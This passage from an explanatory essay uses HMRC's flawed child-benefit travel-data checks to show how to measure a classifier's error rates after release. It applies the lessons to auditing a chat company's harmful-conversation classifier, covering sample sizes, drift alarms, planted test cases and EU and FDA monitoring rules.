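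The other half has several possible causes. The longer period brought in older trips, including some from before the child was born. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, once problems had emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made it easier to be confirmed as eligible. If so, part of the fall comes from a change in the labels, because some people whom HMRC accepted by phone might have counted as ineligible in the pilot, when it ended payments to anyone who did not reply. Some labels may have been wrong in both periods, too harsh in the pilot and too lenient in the rollout.

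### Labels that arrive late

The public could not learn how many families HMRC had wrongly targeted until HMRC had resolved their cases, and the published figure changed a lot in the meantime. In a letter to Parliament, Marks (2026), the head of HMRC, gave the totals as they stood at the end of each month, except for the last, which were as of 27 July.

| | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Eligible, as a share of closed cases |
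|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 81% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 92% |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 92% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 73% |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 59% |
| April | 14,100 | 9,500 | 100 | 60% |
| July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 61% |

HMRC could clear eligible claimants quickly. It reinstated 5,327 by mid-November through a simplified employment check, and many other eligible claimants had a strong reason to send proof. Ineligible claims took longer, and HMRC settled most of them in January and February. The cases HMRC closed first were not representative of the rest, as was also true of the first batch of fraud findings that Michigan reviewed.

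Dividing by all the suspended cases creates the opposite problem, because the error rate looks too low while many cases are undecided. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* quotes HMRC's first figure of 3,673 customers confirmed as eligible out of 23,794 by 31 October. That is 15%, but almost all the others were still waiting for a decision. Laleye's *HMRC warning* (2025) gives the official count at the end of November as 14,994, or 63%. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that Marks told Parliament in January that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong, then lowered this to about 60% in March.

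The drop from 71% was a correction of earlier counts. Marks explained that HMRC had learned from its checks that it was underestimating how well the exercise worked. His later table gives 10,800 eligible claimants for the end of November, over 4,000 fewer than the government announced at the time.

The remaining differences are mostly about what to count. The National Audit Office's 59% is 14,156 of all 23,794 cases, including those still open. Without the open cases it would be 61%, the same as HMRC's figure for July. The National Audit Office also said in a press release that "over 8000" eligible claimants had their payments suspended. This seems to count the 8,829 who proved their eligibility in an enquiry, but not the 5,327 whom the employment check cleared. HMRC had suspended payments to both groups, about 14,000 claimants in total.

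HMRC could have avoided most of the confusion by publishing a range for the eligible share. At the end of November, the range would have been 45% to 96%, with the low end assuming that every open case proved ineligible and the high end that every one proved eligible. By the end of February, it had narrowed to 58% to 60%. Even that was slightly too low, because some claimants appealed successfully and HMRC changed their labels from ineligible to eligible.

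### What a small sample would have shown

Before the rollout, an official assessment called the risk of such errors "remote", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. HMRC could have tested that claim with a small labelled sample.

Suppose HMRC had drawn 200 of the new matches at random in summer 2025 and investigated them without suspending any payments. It would have cleared about 45 of them by searching its own payroll records, before writing to any families. Full enquiries would have found about 76 of the 200 ineligible, or 38%. The 95% Wilson interval is 32% to 45%, well below the 61% that had justified immediate suspensions in the pilot.

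HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and then, in mid-September, scaled up to between 1,400 and 5,200 a week. The full enquiries would have taken months, but if HMRC had waited for the results of those first 2,000, it could have stopped before suspending payments to another 21,800 families.

A sample of 200 would have been too small to expose the worst problem, which was in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, and the Home Office had no record of their return. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated, 744 (90%) were eligible. A random 200 would have included only about seven of the 826, so HMRC would have needed a separate sample there. Neither sample would show how many claimants living abroad the travel data missed, because HMRC investigated only the claimants it flagged.

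HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now looks at payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data as well as flights, and gives people at least a month to reply before suspending anything. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the 39% in the first rollout, but five-sixths of the new cases were still open. In the first rollout, the ineligible share was only 8% when half the cases were open. A fair comparison would use cases of the same age, for example all enquiries nine months after HMRC opened them. HMRC is considering using a longer period of travel data, which would again require a new test.

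### Audits at fixed intervals

The chat company can avoid HMRC's mistake by repeating the measurement at fixed intervals. Each time, it draws a new random sample of recent conversations, has people label them without seeing the classifier's output, and recalculates the error rates. The sample has to be new because rerunning an unchanged classifier on the old answer set mostly reproduces the old result, however much the conversations have changed. The fixed schedule matters because a company that runs audits only after complaints will not look for the errors that nobody complains about.

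Suppose each audit contains 100 harmful conversations. The classifier catches 80 in the first audit. In the next, more of the harmful conversations are in Portuguese, and the classifier catches 60. The 95% intervals for sensitivity are 71% to 87% and 50% to 69%. If sensitivity had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand pairs of audits.

Even if the true sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%, the two samples may happen to look more alike, and the company could miss the drop. The next table gives the approximate chance that two audits differ by more than luck would normally explain, using the usual 5% limit.

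| Harmful conversations in each audit | True fall from 80% to 60% | True fall from 80% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 40% |
| 400 | over 99% | 90% |

An audit with 100 harmful conversations will therefore usually detect the larger fall but miss the smaller one more than half the time. Finding those 100 requires labelling about 10,000 random conversations.

A company that can't afford this every month can label 500 unflagged conversations a month and run the full audit less often. As shown earlier, that sample is large enough to tell World B from World A. It is too small to reveal a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, which would raise the expected number of misses in the sample only from one to two. If the company handles 100,000 conversations a month, such a fall would add 200 misses each month until the next full audit.

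Labelling takes much less work when existing records supply the labels. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the sepsis model's AUC for every week of their study, which was possible because a computer could apply the definitions to the hospital's records. They found no decline. But such labels depend on what the hospital did. Wong and colleagues note that their definition leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics, and repeating the check every week would still miss those patients.

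#### After every change

A classifier needs a new test as soon as it is changed. The company can first run the old and new versions on the same labelled conversations and count the cases on which they differ, which reveals a small drop in performance more reliably than testing each version on a different sample. It then also needs new cases, because the old ones have probably been used to tune the classifier. If the definition of harm has changed, labellers have to relabel the old answer set before anyone compares the results.

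The test should cover the whole procedure, including any human checks. HMRC's pilot tested a procedure in which experienced staff removed doubtful matches. Its result did not apply to a rollout without that step, even though both matched claimants with flights.

### Drift alarms

Labelling is slow, so many organisations also install drift alarms, which compare recent data with earlier data and send a warning when the two differ by more than a set amount. These alarms might track the length and language of conversations, the average score, or the number of flags. They need no labels and can run every hour.

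An alarm can detect that the inputs or outputs have changed, but not whether the classifier makes more errors. Suppose sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% and nothing else changes. The number of flags in 100,000 conversations drops from 2,780 to 2,580, which is more than chance would normally explain, so an alarm might go off. But the same drop would occur if the classifier were working as before and the assistant had given harmful advice in about 256 fewer conversations. The company would have to label a sample to find out which had happened.

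Errors can also increase unnoticed because the number of flags may stay the same, as it does in Worlds A and B. Similarly, HMRC did not notice at first that the travel data covered five years instead of one, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot.

With enough data, drift alarms also go off over trivial changes. In 100,000 conversations, a rise in the flagged share from 2.8% to 3.0% is too large to be chance, but it may not matter. Staff will learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Drift alarms are best used to decide when to bring the next audit forward, and that audit is still needed if no alarm goes off.

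### Planting known cases

Another way to get labels quickly is to plant cases whose true category is already known. In airport luggage screening, software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then notifies the screener that the image was artificial. This lets the airport measure how often screeners miss a threat, which it could never do with real bombs because they are so rare. Screeners also see threats more often, which may reduce their tendency to overlook rare targets.

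The chat company could plant 100 harmful conversations among the real ones each month. If the classifier flags 80 and reviewers confirm 72 of those, the whole procedure catches 72%, with 20 cases lost at the classifier and 8 at review. Planted cases can also reveal faults that a separate test of the classifier would miss, such as a broken connection that stops flagged conversations from reaching the reviewers. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, and the company has to remove them from its reported counts and training data.

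The results apply only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. If users start writing in Portuguese and every planted conversation is in English, the classifier can keep catching 80% of the planted cases while missing most of the harmful conversations in Portuguese. The company can reduce this problem by regularly replacing some of the planted cases with real cases that the classifier missed and its audits found.

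### Rules on monitoring after release

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, under a written monitoring plan, and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them, following the provider's instructions. Most of these requirements have yet to take effect because the obligations for high-risk systems were postponed, but makers of medical devices already have to monitor their products under separate EU rules. The Act does not specify how often anyone must label a fresh sample or how large the sample should be.

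In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Like complaints, these reports leave out misses that nobody has noticed. The FDA can also order further studies of some devices after release. A manufacturer that plans to update a device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the intended changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

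These rules cover only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions. The Michigan researchers blamed the adoption of such algorithms by hundreds of hospitals on "loose federal regulations" and the ease of adding a model to existing records software.

The British government board that approved HMRC's use of the travel data was not responsible for how HMRC ran its enquiries, and HMRC did not tell the board about the changes it was planning after the pilot. The board has since introduced an annual check in which public bodies must declare any changes they have made.
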